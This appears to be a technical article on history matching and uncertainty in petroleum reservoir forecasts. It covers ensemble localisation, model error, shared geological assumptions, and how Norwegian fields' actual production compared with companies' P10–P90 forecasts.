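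In some reservoirs, distance from a well is a poor guide to which rock affects it. Seabra and colleagues point out that a circular zone of influence can't distinguish rock along a permeable channel, which may affect the well, from rock on the far side of a barrier, which may not. Other parameters, such as the compressibility of the rock or the depth at which oil gives way to water, have no location from which to measure distance.

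For those cases the program can judge each correlation by its size. Lunde (2026), in *An Ensemble Information Filter*, describes a version that ignores any correlation below a threshold such as 3/√n, where n is the number of members. With 100 members, the threshold is 0.3. This removes most of the chance correlations but also any real effect weaker than 0.3, and a field may have many of those. A gentler rule, which Silva and colleagues use, shrinks a correlation ρ by the factor

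r = ρ² / (ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/n)

With 100 members, a correlation of 0.5 keeps 95% of its weight and one of 0.1 keeps half. The formula requires the true correlation, but the program has only the ensemble's noisy estimate, so a correlation of 0.1 that arose by chance still keeps half its weight. In Silva and colleagues' test with 100 members, this rule alone raised the variance the dummies kept from 35% to 75%.

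The machine-learning correction in the table improves the estimate without further simulator runs. It trains a fast statistical model on the existing runs, uses it to predict the data for 5,000 new realisations, and calculates the correlations from those. Seabra and colleagues applied this to carbon dioxide storage in rock with channels, using a neural network to generate the 5,000 permeability maps. Their ensemble also kept much more variance than one without localisation, at a similar quality of fit.

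These corrections can leave too much spread. With 100 members, the real parameters in Silva and colleagues' test kept 33% of their variance, against 24% in the reference run, so the program probably discarded some real information along with the noise. This error is much smaller than keeping 9%, and safer for most decisions.

Lunde, who works at Equinor and the University of Bergen, builds the restriction into the method itself. The method assumes that each cell depends directly only on its neighbours and estimates only those links, which leaves far fewer quantities to misestimate from a small ensemble. The aim is to avoid a separate localisation step, which usually requires manual tuning.

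### Model error

More members and better localisation don't help if every member has the same flaw. Such a flaw causes model error, which is the gap between reality and the best that a model of the chosen form can do. The flaw may be a coarse grid, physics that the simulator leaves out, or a parameter fixed at the wrong value. Standard history matching assumes that there is no model error.

Suppose engineers want to estimate a quantity with a prior standard deviation of 10, and they have 100 readings, each with independent noise of 5. Combining the readings reduces the posterior standard deviation to about 0.5. But a flaw in the simulator biases every comparison by 3 in the same direction, so the estimate is off by about 3, or six posterior standard deviations. The 95% range extends only about 1 to either side of the estimate and therefore excludes the true value.

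Extra data made this worse. After a single reading, the standard deviation would have been 4.5 and the bias would have moved the estimate by 2.4, about half a standard deviation. With 400 readings, the estimate would be off by 12 standard deviations. Averaging reduces independent noise but not a shared bias, so the stated uncertainty keeps falling while the actual error stays near 3.

JPT's *Bayesian-Style History Matching* (2016), a summary of the conference paper SPE 175121, warns of this danger in real fields. The usual methods assume that a model can reproduce field data to within measurement error, which models of real fields can't do. The paper shows that engineers risk underestimating uncertainty when they fit realistic but inaccurate models to many field measurements. According to the summary, underestimated uncertainty is a chronic problem that better simulation and matching techniques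 have not solved.

Evensen (2018), in *Accounting for model errors in iterative ensemble smoothers*, explains that if a team leaves out an important source of uncertainty, the update may also push other parameters to unphysical values to compensate. The model then fits the past because two errors cancel, but they may stop cancelling when a new well opens or the injection rate changes.

### Adding the error to the model

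The obvious fix is to treat the error as one more unknown. In the example with 100 readings, the engineers could allow for an unknown bias shared by all the readings, with a standard deviation of 3. The posterior standard deviation would then be 2.9 instead of 0.5, and the truth would lie about one standard deviation from the estimate. A cruder fix is to assume that the readings are noisier. Raising the assumed noise from 5 to 30 would give about the same posterior standard deviation for 100 readings, but with 400 readings it would fall to 1.5, because the program would still treat the errors as independent.

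Rammay, Elsheikh and Chen (2019), in *Quantification of prediction uncertainty using imperfect subsurface models with model error estimation*, tested the repair on a synthetic reservoir. A detailed model with a 75 by 75 grid stood in for the real field, and they tried to match its output with a coarse 5 by 5 model. They used two years of data with 2% noise to forecast the next four years, including production from a well that opened only after those two years. Each experiment ran eight passes of ES-MDA on five separate ensembles of 100 members.

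To learn what the coarse grid gets wrong, they first ran 100 pairs of detailed and coarse models and recorded the differences over time. The differences had regular shapes, so a few curves could describe most of them. During history matching, ES-MDA adjusted the permeabilities along with the size of two such curves for each of seven series of well data. They included the remaining irregular differences in the measurement noise.

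In the first experiment, the 95% ranges from ordinary history matching covered only 1–1.3% of the future data and were too narrow to see on the plots. Adding the error model raised coverage to 77–82%, still short of 95%. For the historical period, coverage rose only from 6–11% to 29–31%.

In the first experiment, repeating the whole exercise would not have given a warning, because all five ordinary ensembles settled on much the same wrong permeabilities. Even their combined ranges did not include the true ones. The second experiment used rock with channels that the coarse grid blurred, and the five ensembles produced different permeability maps, a visible sign of trouble. Individually, their ranges covered at most 12% of the true permeabilities. Together they covered 60%, partly because some of the fitted values were extreme. They also predicted that water would reach one well between the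 second and third years, but it arrived after the fifth because a barrier of poor rock separated that well from the injected water. Agreement between repeated runs was therefore no evidence that the answer was right, although disagreement was informative when it appeared.

Rammay and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a more accurate model from which to learn the errors, and that it can't correct errors the more accurate model shares. For example, if a team leaves a geological fault out of both its fine and coarse grids, comparing the two won't reveal the omission.

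Evensen's approach adds the errors directly to the simulator's inputs, for example as mistakes in the recorded production rates that drive the simulation, so it needs no such pair of models. ES-MDA then estimates the errors along with the rock properties. The team still has to state in advance how large the errors might be and how long they persist. Forecasting is also a problem because, unlike permeability, the errors may change after the history ends. An error estimated for last year's rates applies to next year only to the extent that such errors persist.

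### Inflation and ranges that are too wide

A team can also widen a collapsed ensemble directly. Covariance inflation moves every member away from the ensemble average by the same factor λ:

mⱼ(new) = m̄ + λ (mⱼ − m̄)

(The coefficient α in ES-MDA is also called inflation, but it enlarges the assumed measurement error, not the ensemble's spread.) In the example with 50 irrelevant data, a λ of 1.42 would restore the lost spread, but it would also widen the spread of any parameter that the data had properly determined. In the example with the shared bias, the centre would still be wrong by 3, and λ would have to be slightly more than 3 for the 95% range to reach the truth. An engineer who didn't know the bias could not calculate that value. *Enhancing Exploration in Ensemble Kalman Inversion via Covariance Inflation and Projected Dropout* (2026) uses inflation for a different purpose, to make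 an ensemble search more widely.

*Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026) treats a forecast band tighter than the measurement noise as a symptom of excessive collapse in the ensemble's spread. Such a band is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't prove excessive collapse, since 100 unbiased readings with noise of 5 do justify a standard deviation of 0.5. Dummy parameters are a cleaner test for chance correlations because the right answer for them is known, but they can't detect model error.

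An ensemble's spread can also stay too wide. Di Federico and colleagues used 1,000 members and ten passes to match a model of about half a million cells, with river channels running through it, to 250 days of well data. When ES-MDA adjusted the permeability of each cell directly, the P10–P90 ranges for the well rates shrank to 12% of their original width, but the channels came out smeared and broken. In a second version, a neural network generated each map from 1,024 numbers, and ES-MDA adjusted those numbers. The channels stayed realistic, but the ranges shrank to only 31% of their original width, and the average error in the fit was 90 barrels a day, compared with 33 in the first version. Using up to 40 passes made no real difference.

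Di Federico and colleagues ran two Monte Carlo methods on the same 1,024 numbers to find out which width was right for the second version, using a fast neural network in place of the simulator. The two methods agreed, fitted the data better than ES-MDA and gave narrower ranges. The ES-MDA ranges had been too wide, probably because a regression line is a very poor description of how those numbers relate to oil flow. The researchers add that engineers who expect ensembles to collapse may take a wide range as a sign that the method is working. Their tests assumed that the simulator and the geological concept were right, and they drew each "true" reservoir from the same family as the ensemble members. A width that is correct under those conditions could still be much too narrow for a real field.

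## Assumptions that every member shares

Before anyone can simulate a field, geologists have to decide what kind of rock body it is, such as sand in winding river channels or sand in broad sheets. This decision, called the geological concept, limits what the members can look like. Under the channel concept, changing the random seed moves the channels but never produces a sheet. If the sand really lies in sheets, every member is wrong in the same way, so a narrow spread between them is not evidence that they are right.

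### A thousand realisations of one concept

More realisations don't help, because Bayes' theorem can only scale a scenario's prior probability up or down. Suppose a team gives channels a probability of 95% and sheets 5%, and then collects data that are 100 times as likely if the sand lies in sheets. The probability of sheets rises to 84%. But if the team simulated only channels, it in effect gave sheets a probability of zero, which no data can raise. Smalley, Walker and Belvedere make this point about any scenario that a team fails to identify at the start, in *A practical approach for applying Bayesian logic to determine the probabilities*.

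The missing scenario also makes the spread too small. The variance of a forecast Q has two parts:

Var(Q) = average variance within scenarios + variance of the scenario averages

Suppose the two concepts are equally plausible. The field would yield 100 million cubic metres on average with channels and 60 million with sheets, with a standard deviation of 10 million either way. The total variance is 10² + 20², or 500, so the correct standard deviation is about 22 million. An ensemble of only channel models gives 10 million. Increasing the ensemble from fifty members to a thousand makes that estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 22 million.

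Less dramatic assumptions can have the same effect. Realisations usually share one variogram and one histogram. Barrela, Demyanov and Azevedo (2018) object in *Coupling geologically consistent geostatistical history matching with parameter uncertainty quantification* that this treats both as certain. In practice, the wells are a biased sample, which distorts the histogram, and there are too few to establish a reliable horizontal variogram.

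Production data can sometimes reveal a bias that the models in an ensemble share. When Shishaev and colleagues matched the Brugge test field, one well's record lay partly outside the range of their initial ensemble, a sign that the starting models were biased around that well. History matching moved the models towards the record but left a larger mismatch there than at other wells. But a wrong concept doesn't always produce a visible mismatch. In *From Models to Performance Assessment*, the hydrologist John Bredehoeft (2003) warns that modellers can often calibrate a wrong or incomplete concept adequately.

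### The PUNQ-S3 exercise

A European project called PUNQ (Production forecasting with UNcertainty Quantification) gave several teams the same field and compared their forecast ranges. Ten universities, research institutes and oil companies took part. One of them created PUNQ-S3, the small synthetic reservoir that Silva and colleagues later used to measure lost variance. *4D Seismic History Matching Incorporating Unsupervised Learning* (2019) describes the reservoir as having five layers, 1,761 active cells and six producing wells. Water-filled rock to the north and west keeps the pressure up, and a fault seals the other two sides.

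The organisers simulated eight years of history, which included a year of well tests, three years with the wells shut and four years of production. They added noise to the data and gave it to the other participants with some geological information. Each team had to forecast the total oil produced over the first 16.5 years and state how uncertain the forecast was.

In *Methods for quantifying the uncertainty of production forecasts*, Floris, Bush and colleagues (2001) compared the teams' answers and found that many of the ranges missed the true total. The main influence on a team's range was its choice of parameters and starting models. For instance, a team may adjust only one permeability per layer to save computing time, but this also assumes that no layer is permeable at one end and tight at the other.

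In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Production Forecasts*, Barker and colleagues (2001) added results from three more methods and argued for a somewhat different interpretation of the comparison. The first method, importance sampling, generates models from the prior and weights each by how well it fits the data. The second adjusts the model's rock properties at a few chosen points and interpolates between them. The third, Markov chain Monte Carlo, is a random search that visits models in proportion to their posterior probability.

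The original result calls for caution because the exercise had only one true field. If that field was unusual for its geological description, even correctly calculated ranges could all have missed it. Because of this possibility, ten misses on one field are much weaker evidence than one miss on each of ten fields.

A later paper, *Quantifying Uncertainty for the PUNQ-S3 Problem in a Bayesian Setting*, disputes the finding that randomised maximum likelihood gives biased ranges. This method draws one model from the prior and one noisy copy of the data, then searches for the model that is the best compromise between them. Repeating this with new draws builds an ensemble. When the researchers implemented the method correctly, the true production fell inside the band of forecasts. The ensemble Kalman filter, a relative of ES-MDA that processes the data in time order, gave a similar range.

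So at least part of the original failure came from poor implementation, and sound Bayesian methods do reasonably well on PUNQ-S3. But the organisers knew the true field when they supplied the geological information, and a team that starts from a suitable prior can get a sensible range. The exercise does not test what happens when the geologists are wrong about the kind of rock.

### Expert interpretations and surprises

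Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007), in *What do you think this is?*, measured how often geologists make that mistake. They invented a slice of rock that had stretched along a fault and later been compressed along the same fault, which geologists call inversion. They calculated the seismic image that such rock would produce, printed it on paper and asked 412 geoscientists at conferences, workshops and universities to interpret it.

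Only 21% recognised inversion. The most common answer, at 26%, was thrusting, which involves compression alone. Bond and colleagues conclude that 79% applied the wrong concept. That is a little harsh, because the figure includes the 32% of answers that were too unclear to classify. About 31% of the classifiable answers were right. The test was also harder than real work in some respects, since the image allowed several geologically sound interpretations and the participants could not collect more data or test their ideas.

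Long experience made no difference, as 76% of students and 76% of people with more than 15 years' experience got it wrong. Specialists leaned only slightly towards their own field; 29% of experts in thrusting saw thrusts, compared with 27% of everyone else. Thoroughness seems to have mattered more. Of participants who used one technique, such as tracing the layers, 13% were right, compared with 52% of the 31 who used three. Bond and colleagues think the number of techniques indicates how intensely a person examined the image.

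As an ensemble, the 412 drawings include the true concept, but a vote would have chosen a wrong one. People working separately still made the same mistake, and separately developed language models can also share errors. If a company builds a thousand realisations on one of these drawings, its ensemble no longer includes even the minority view.

Later data sometimes overturn a conceptual model already in use. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, calls this a surprise and estimates, from limited data, that it happens in 20–30% of groundwater model analyses. Voss (2005), introducing the paper, puts the figure at roughly a quarter. For example, Rashid and O'Malley (2026) report in *Ranking Competing geologic interpretations via foundation-model-assisted generative hydrologic inversion* that the operator of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a nuclear-waste repository in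 New Mexico, changed its conceptual model of an important water-bearing layer, the Culebra Dolomite, after new field data arrived.

The estimate could be too high, because hydrologists are more likely to write about a model that failed spectacularly than about one that held up. It could also be too low, because a wrong concept counts as a surprise only if someone collects the data that expose it.

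Even a moderate rate of surprises makes the outer parts of a forecast much less reliable. Suppose a company's ranges are perfectly calibrated whenever its concept is right, which is three times in four. When the concept is wrong, the outcome lands far outside the ensemble half the time and inside the P10–P90 range the other half. The P10–P90 range, which should miss 20% of outcomes, then misses 27.5%. The P1–P99 range, which should miss 2%, misses 14%, seven times as many. A check of P10–P90 coverage in a few fields could easily overlook the increase from 20% to 27.5%, and it would not test the P1–P99 range at all.

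### Anchoring on a base case

Anchoring is the failure to move far enough from a first idea or an accepted view. Bond and colleagues give the example of a seismic image from the Gulf of Mexico, where interpreters know that salt shapes much of the geology and may not consider anything else. Many participants in their study asked where in the world their image came from. Smalley and colleagues add that after spending heavily on detailed models of one scenario, a team may resist alternatives that would mean starting again.

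A team that starts from a base case can anchor on it. The engineers may vary the oil volume, the connectivity of the sand and the way oil and water flow past each other, with a low, middle and high value for each. The combinations make 27 models, but all of them share the same basic picture of the field. In 2008, Bentley and Smith proposed starting instead from several distinct geological concepts and building models of each.

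In *Resource vs. Decision Models and Supervised Clustering*, slides from a Norwegian seminar, Bentley, Oxlade and Ringrose (2017) illustrate the idea with a tree. Its branches are different descriptions of the rock, for example with stacked or merged sand channels and open or sealed faults. Each path through the tree is a model that someone built deliberately and can defend. The three researchers write that a large set of random simulations is on a bad day "just a way of being wrong 5000 times", though they concede that on a good day it may explore the uncertainty exhaustively.

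Scenario trees have a weakness too, also acknowledged in the slides: someone has to assign probabilities to the branches. One North Sea case combined three depths for the contact between oil and water, two types of map, three ways of adjusting the map, nine descriptions of sand quality and two positions for the edge of the sand, giving 324 models. The slides list two sets of probabilities for the nine sand descriptions, and two sets of results. The P10–P90 range for oil in place is 26 to 120 million barrels in one set of results and 20 to 88 million in the other. Bentley and colleagues remark that subjective choice still governs the outcome, and they prefer methods that make such choices easy to notice.

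### When the permeable cells connect

Many simulated maps share a Gaussian assumption that teams may not realise they have made. It matters most where fluid can flow along a fast route.

Suppose a grid has ten rows and ten columns. Ten of the 100 cells have a permeability of 1,000 millidarcies and the rest have 10. Water enters on the left and moves only along its row. If the ten permeable cells fill one row, that row has a permeability of 1,000. If each row has one permeable cell, every row has an effective permeability of 10/(9/10 + 1/1,000), or about 11. Water therefore first reaches the right side about 90 times sooner when the permeable cells fill one row, although the total flow is only about ten times as large. A modeller who gets the connections between permeable cells wrong makes a much bigger error in the first arrival time than in the total flow.

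Both grids have the same histogram, but their variograms differ because the permeable cells in the first one line up. Zinn and Harvey (2003), in *When good statistical models of aquifer heterogeneity go bad*, compared three fields with near-identical histograms and variograms. The first was a Gaussian field, in which the middle values form connected regions and the highest and lowest values sit in isolated patches. They transformed it to make the other two, so that the connected regions held the highest values in one and the lowest in the other.

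Water moved through them very differently. In their review *Connectivity metrics for subsurface flow and transport*, Renard and Allard (2013) report that dissolved substances travelled much faster through the field with connected high values, and that the gap grew as permeability became more variable. The first arrivals came earlier than in the Gaussian field, and the last traces took longer to leave because some of the substance had moved into slow-flowing rock. The field with connected low values behaved the opposite way.

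A variogram can't distinguish these fields because it compares cells only in pairs. Renard and Allard explain that the relation between two points does not depend on what lies between them, so it does not show whether a permeable path joins them.

The mathematics of sequential Gaussian simulation therefore determines the rest of the pattern, and it tends to scatter the extremes, as in the earlier sandstone test. Suppose two neighbouring cells have a correlation of 0.8. If one is above the median, there is an 80% chance that the other is too. If one is in the top 10% of values, the chance that the other is too falls to 56%. It is 38% for the top 1% and 26% for the top 0.1%. A long path made entirely of the most permeable cells is therefore very unlikely in a realisation, even if the variogram is exactly right. Most of a hundred realisations would contain no such path, and a team worried about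 early water, or about waste leaking from a repository, could wrongly conclude that the risk is low.

Some modellers defended the Gaussian choice as neutral, arguing that it has maximum entropy, meaning the most disorder that the variogram and histogram allow. Journel and Zhang (2006) reject this defence in *The Necessity of a Multiple-Point Prior Model* because assuming disorder is itself a strong claim about rock. Srivastava and Leuangthong (2012) question in *On Maximizing Spatial Entropy* whether Gaussian models have maximum entropy.

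Extra data may not correct a shared assumption. Renard and Allard describe an experiment in which Kerrou and colleagues fitted Gaussian models to an invented aquifer with channels. When they used many measurements, the stated uncertainty became very small, but the forecasts were biased. The fitted models reproduced the measured values and the variogram, but not the connectivity of the channels.

The same review reports a more encouraging result from Zhou and colleagues, who started an ensemble Kalman filter from an incorrect prior and still recovered the channels. Renard and Allard suggest that the filter succeeded partly because it does not force the members to keep their initial pattern, and partly because the measurements over time contained enough information to locate the channels. A wrong starting assumption is less harmful when the method allows the data to override it.

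### Training images

A modeller who expects channels or cracks can give the program a training image, a picture of the kind of pattern the rock should have. The image need not match the field at any particular point. The program that Journel and Zhang used cuts the image into small patches and groups similar ones. It then builds a map one patch at a time, choosing each patch to fit the well data and the patches already in place.

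One test used a photograph of cracked soil, treating the cracks as highly permeable paths. The program received 50 sampled values. A Gaussian simulation received the same values plus the variogram of the whole picture, which a real team would not have. All the Gaussian maps had too little connectivity. The program did best with a training image that had the right sort of cracks, but even with a poor one that mixed cracks with random texture, it did better than the Gaussian method.

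However, the Gaussian maps did unexpectedly well in a flow test. Water entered at the four corners, and oil left through a well in the centre. Forecasts from 30 Gaussian maps bracketed the true production, and forecasts from 30 crack maps did too, in a narrower band. Journel and Zhang suggest that the cracks ran in every direction, so the water swept the oil out evenly. They expected the Gaussian maps to do worse with four producing wells at the corners instead of one in the centre. Whether the missing connections matter therefore depends on the question. An ensemble that accurately forecasts total production may still be unsuitable for forecasting when water reaches a particular well.

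A training image also replaces one assumption with another, and if every member copies the same image, they all share its mistakes. Teams benefit when they use several images or let the data adjust the assumptions. Barrela and colleagues did the latter with a partly synthetic field of braided river deposits. They varied the variogram ranges, the histograms and the leakiness of the faults during history matching, which improved the match to past production. *3D latent diffusion models for parameterizing and history matching multiscenario facies systems* (2025) describes a similar approach, using a neural network that can generate rock models from a range of geological scenarios. In three synthetic tests, the data substantially narrowed the possible scenarios, but only among those the network could already generate.

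### Weighted scenarios and the ones nobody lists

Smalley and colleagues weighted their scenarios for a real offshore field. The field had been producing for over a decade, and BP was considering whether to develop a neighbouring segment. The first well there found oil in all three layers of sand, as expected. The next two found water in some layers. The water was at inconsistent depths and the pressures differed from well to well because something was dividing the reservoir into compartments.

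A group that included outside experts listed 12 explanations. Some involved sediment that had slumped soon after it settled, and others involved faults, the original layout of the sand or later chemical changes. The group gave each explanation a starting probability. For each explanation, it then judged whether the chance of seeing each of 21 pieces of evidence was high, medium or low. After the calculation, only the slumping explanations kept a significant probability, and changing the starting probabilities made very little difference.

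That stability is only weakly reassuring, because multiplying 21 likelihoods treats the pieces of evidence as independent, and several readings from the same three wells may overlap. Suppose each piece favours one scenario over another by 1.5 to 1. If all 21 are independent, the final odds are about 5,000 to 1, but if they amount to only seven independent pieces, the odds are 17 to 1. Double counting would also make the starting probabilities seem unimportant. Even so, the exercise made the team consider 12 explanations before it built any detailed models, which is probably more useful than the exact percentages.

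Rashid and O'Malley automated more of the work. They gave written geological descriptions to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which generated a set of maps for each. For each set, they trained a neural network to find a map that fitted 250 readings of water pressure. They then simulated the flow and ranked the descriptions by error. In 595 synthetic tests, the most faithful description beat a mismatched one 82.5% of the time. A correct but less precise description beat the mismatched one only 65.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%, so the wrong geology ranked above roughly correct geology in about a third of cases. Many real sites have far fewer than 250 readings. For the repository in New Mexico, the operator's revised concept ranked above the original, with an error about 12% lower.

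Both methods can only rank the scenarios on their list. Smalley and colleagues rescale the probabilities to add up to one, which assumes that the list covers every possibility. If the true scenario is missing, its probability goes to whichever listed scenario explains the evidence least badly. Suppose the list has two scenarios that start out equally likely, and the evidence has one chance in 1,000 under the first and one in 100,000 under the second. After rescaling, the first has a probability of 99%, even though the evidence was very unlikely under both.

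An ensemble with two concepts reveals more uncertainty than an ensemble with one, even if a third is missing. Geologists have recommended working with several hypotheses for more than a century, but *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research* finds that groundwater modellers rarely define and test even one. Nobody can list every scenario, which is a reason not to take an ensemble's percentages literally, especially those near 0% or 100%.

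Teams can also look for signs of a missing scenario by checking, before rescaling, whether even the best one fits the data to within measurement error. If it doesn't, the list is probably incomplete. This check won't catch a wrong concept that fits well, so Bredehoeft (2005) recommends collecting as much data as is feasible, by different methods, since more data of the same kind may fit the wrong concept equally well. In a study of the Wilcox aquifer in Texas, described by Renard and Allard, water-level measurements were not enough to establish which bodies of sand were connected. In a tracer test, hydrologists add a detectable substance at one well and watch for it at another, which can indicate directly whether a path joins the two.

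## What actual production showed about the forecasts

Lost spread and missing scenarios should both make forecast ranges too narrow. Tests on synthetic reservoirs can show how this happens, but measuring how narrow the ranges are in practice requires production data from real fields. Norway's records allow this comparison because its petroleum regulator has collected companies' probabilistic forecasts since the mid-1990s. Researchers who compared these forecasts with actual production found that far fewer than 80% of outcomes fell inside the P10–P90 ranges.

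### How to score a range

Clayton Deutsch devised an accuracy plot that checks coverage for many ranges instead of one. For every forecast, an analyst calculates the central 10% range, the central 20% range and so on, then finds the share of outcomes that fell inside the ranges at each percentage. The plot shows that share against the percentage. Points for a well-calibrated method lie along the diagonal, and points for an overconfident one lie below it.

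Counting how often actual production fell within the forecasts' central ranges doesn't show whether the misses were high or low. Nesvold and Bratvold (2022), in *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*, use a related plot that does. They find the percentile of each forecast at which actual production fell, then sort the percentiles. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Optimistic forecasts produce too many low percentiles, and overconfident ones produce too many at both ends.

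A method can pass these tests and still be of little use. If a company gave every field the same wide range, its coverage could be exactly 80%, but the forecasts would not help it tell a good field from a poor one. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also rewards narrow ranges, provided that they are in the right place:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that production will be x or less, and y is the actual production. The term 1(x ≥ y) is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero, and higher scores are worse. For an ensemble of equally likely members, the CRPS equals the average distance between the members and y, minus half the average distance between two members picked at random with replacement.

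Take three forecasts for one field, in millions of cubic metres:

| Members | Score if the field produces 5.2 | Score if it produces 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 only | 2.8 | 0 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 4, 8 and 12 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The wide ensemble scores best of the ensembles when the centre is wrong and worst when it is right. The score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. The score is in units of volume, so large fields would dominate an average. Nesvold and Bratvold therefore score the fields on a logarithmic scale.

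### Four years of oil from 32 fields

When a company commits to developing a Norwegian field, it sends the regulator a low, a mean and a high forecast for each year of the field's life. These forecasts are confidential, but Bratvold and colleagues got access by agreeing not to name any company or field. Their 2020 paper was the first public study of how good such probabilistic forecasts are.

The government approved 85 oil and gas fields from 1995 to 2017. Bratvold and colleagues looked only at oil and dropped fields with poor or missing data, which left 56. They then moved each forecast so that its first year matched the actual first year of production, because a late start would otherwise look like a bad reservoir forecast. Late starts were common, with 69% of projects missing their date and an average delay of 202 days. Aligning the forecasts removed one more field. For 23 of the remaining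 55, the operator had supplied no P10 and P90 or had repeated the mean in their place, which left 32 fields with a range to test.

The test used total production over the first four years because early production most affects a project's value, and companies often later drill wells that the original forecast did not include. Windows of two to seven years gave similar results.

Of the 32 fields, ten (31%) produced an amount inside their P10–P90 range, nineteen (59%) fell below P10, and three exceeded P90. Production was below the central forecast in 27 fields (84%), and about 30% of the fields produced less than half of their mean forecast. If the ranges had been correct and the fields independent, the probability of ten or fewer falling inside would have been about three in a billion. Fields share operators and suppliers, so the true probability is higher, but bad luck is still not a serious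 explanation.

One step in the calculation may have made the overconfidence look worse than it was. Operators gave a range for each year, and annual P10s do not generally add up to a four-year P10, so Bratvold and colleagues fitted a distribution to each year's mean and P10, then added the means and the variances. Adding variances treats the years as independent, but poor rock that reduces production in one year will usually reduce it in the next. If each year has a standard deviation of 1, the four-year total has a standard deviation of 2 when the years are independent and 4 when they rise and fall together. The tested ranges may therefore have been as narrow as half the width the operators intended.

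Forecasts did not improve over the period, even though the annual number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600%. On a smoothed curve, the shortfall was 51% for fields approved in 1996, changed to an excess of 7% for those approved in 2008, and was back to 51% for those approved in 2017. The last part of the curve is the least reliable, because the newest fields had only one to three years of production and fields tend to be furthest behind their forecasts early on. Coverage showed almost no trend and was below 80% in every approval year.

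### The larger follow-up

Nesvold and Bratvold extended the data to 71 fields, partly by recovering forecasts that the first study had discarded because of misprints. Of these, 66 had four years of production.

| After four years | Calibrated forecasts | First study, 32 fields | Follow-up, 66 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below P10 | 10% | 59% | Just over 40% |
| Below the central forecast | About 50% | 84% | Almost 70% |
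| Inside P10–P90 | 80% | 31% | About 50% |

The follow-up used the operators' own cumulative forecasts wherever they existed, so it mostly avoided the problem with adding variances. This may partly explain why its figures are milder, and they are probably the better estimate. Even by these figures the forecasts were poor, and the follow-up found that optimism had, if anything, got worse over three decades.

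Nesvold and Bratvold then removed the optimism by lowering every forecast by the average shortfall. Coverage hardly changed, because the share of fields above P90 rose by about as much as the share below P10 fell. The ranges were too narrow both before and after the correction.

Average production caught up with the forecasts after about ten years. By then, companies had abandoned some disappointing fields and put more money into the good ones, so the catch-up is weak evidence that the original forecasts were accurate. *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022) discounted production at 8.5% a year and found that production in the first four years was worth 31% less than forecast. About a quarter of that loss came from late starts, and the rest came from lower production after the start.

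Forecasts for 32 redevelopment projects on the Norwegian shelf, which began after their fields had started producing, were optimistic and overconfident, but less so than forecasts for new fields. In total, the projects produced 8.3% less than their mean forecasts. The forecasts were slightly better for fields with longer production histories. History matching, or at least having production data, seems to help.

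The Norwegian Offshore Directorate, the regulator, accepts in its review *Project execution on the NCS* (Norwegian continental shelf) that companies mostly overestimate early production. It adds that many fields yield more over their lifetimes than the companies planned, with reserves tending to rise in large fields and fall in small ones. Rystad Energy (2020), a consultancy, reported some improvement in a presentation on the oil industry association's website. For projects from 2014 onwards, resource estimates had fallen by 5% since approval, compared with 13% for those from 2010 to 2014. But estimates for the newer projects had also had less time to fall, and they don't measure delays, because a field can hold the expected volume and still produce it late.

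The directorate's review also covers costs, which the companies forecast much better. Operators normally give a cost range of plus or minus 20%, with 80% confidence that the actual cost will fall within it. Of 66 projects approved from 2007 to 2018, about 73% were within their range, although some projects were unfinished. The government reports updated costs to parliament every year, whereas the production forecasts stay confidential. This may have encouraged better cost estimates, but costs are also easier to forecast than the flow of oil through unseen rock.

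More recent material from the directorate gives no sign that the problem has gone away. *Decisions under uncertainty* (Stordal, 2024), a set of slides for an industry forum, lists overestimated volumes and uncertainty ranges that are too small, and adds "We do not seem to learn". The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Resource report 2026* (2026) has chapters on scenarios to 2050, fields, exploration and the companies on the Norwegian shelf, but none devoted to comparing old field forecasts with actual production.

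### Ranges built around a base case

Many of these ranges probably did not come from ensembles, so their errors do not necessarily show that ensembles failed. Bratvold and colleagues assume that the central number was often a base case and that the figures generally did not come from a consistent analysis of uncertainty. The regulator's early guidelines also did not specify which probabilities the low and high cases should represent. If an operator meant them as P25 and P75, coverage of 50% would be correct. This ambiguity might explain the low coverage of some early ranges, but not why the central value was too high in most fields.

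In a proper ensemble, the annual P10s add up to less than the cumulative P10, unless every member keeps the same rank each year. A member with a poor first year may have a good third one. Yet where operators reported both annual and cumulative P10s, the sum of the annual figures matched the cumulative figure in about 80% of cases. Nesvold and Bratvold suggest that somebody may have picked two members of the ensemble and labelled them P10 and P90. They also note that low and high cases sometimes differ only slightly in their geology.

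The Norwegian record therefore tests only the forecasts that companies submitted, and does not show how the full ensembles would have scored. They might have done better, or their spread might already have collapsed during history matching. The record does show that two decades of better tools for modelling uncertainty did not by themselves give decision-makers better ranges.

### Error, incentives and selection

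Bratvold and colleagues divide the possible causes into honest mistakes and deception. People make the honest mistake when they plan around the details of one project and forget how often something goes wrong in similar projects. Engineers may be unable to predict which problem a field will have, but they can learn from past fields that some problem is likely.

Experts also seem poor at judging which of their own forecasts are good. In a 2011 survey by Nandurdikar and Wallace, which Nesvold and Bratvold describe, project teams rated 75% of their production forecasts as good or excellent. The fields with those forecasts produced no larger a share of what was forecast than the other fields did. *Production Forecasting Optimism* (2015), a conference abstract, draws on the same survey and ranks human bias as the largest cause of shortfalls, ahead of sparse data, the software that chooses well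 positions, and modelling choices such as grid size.

Deception is plausible because the people who make a forecast often want the project to go ahead, and they may have moved to another job before anyone can check the forecast. Tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance similarly reward language models for guessing. As evidence of deception, Bratvold and colleagues note that forecasts were more optimistic after periods of low oil prices, when a project needs more oil to look profitable. The oil price explained only about 5% of the variation in the smoothed shortfall curve for the same year, but 57% with a lag of three years.

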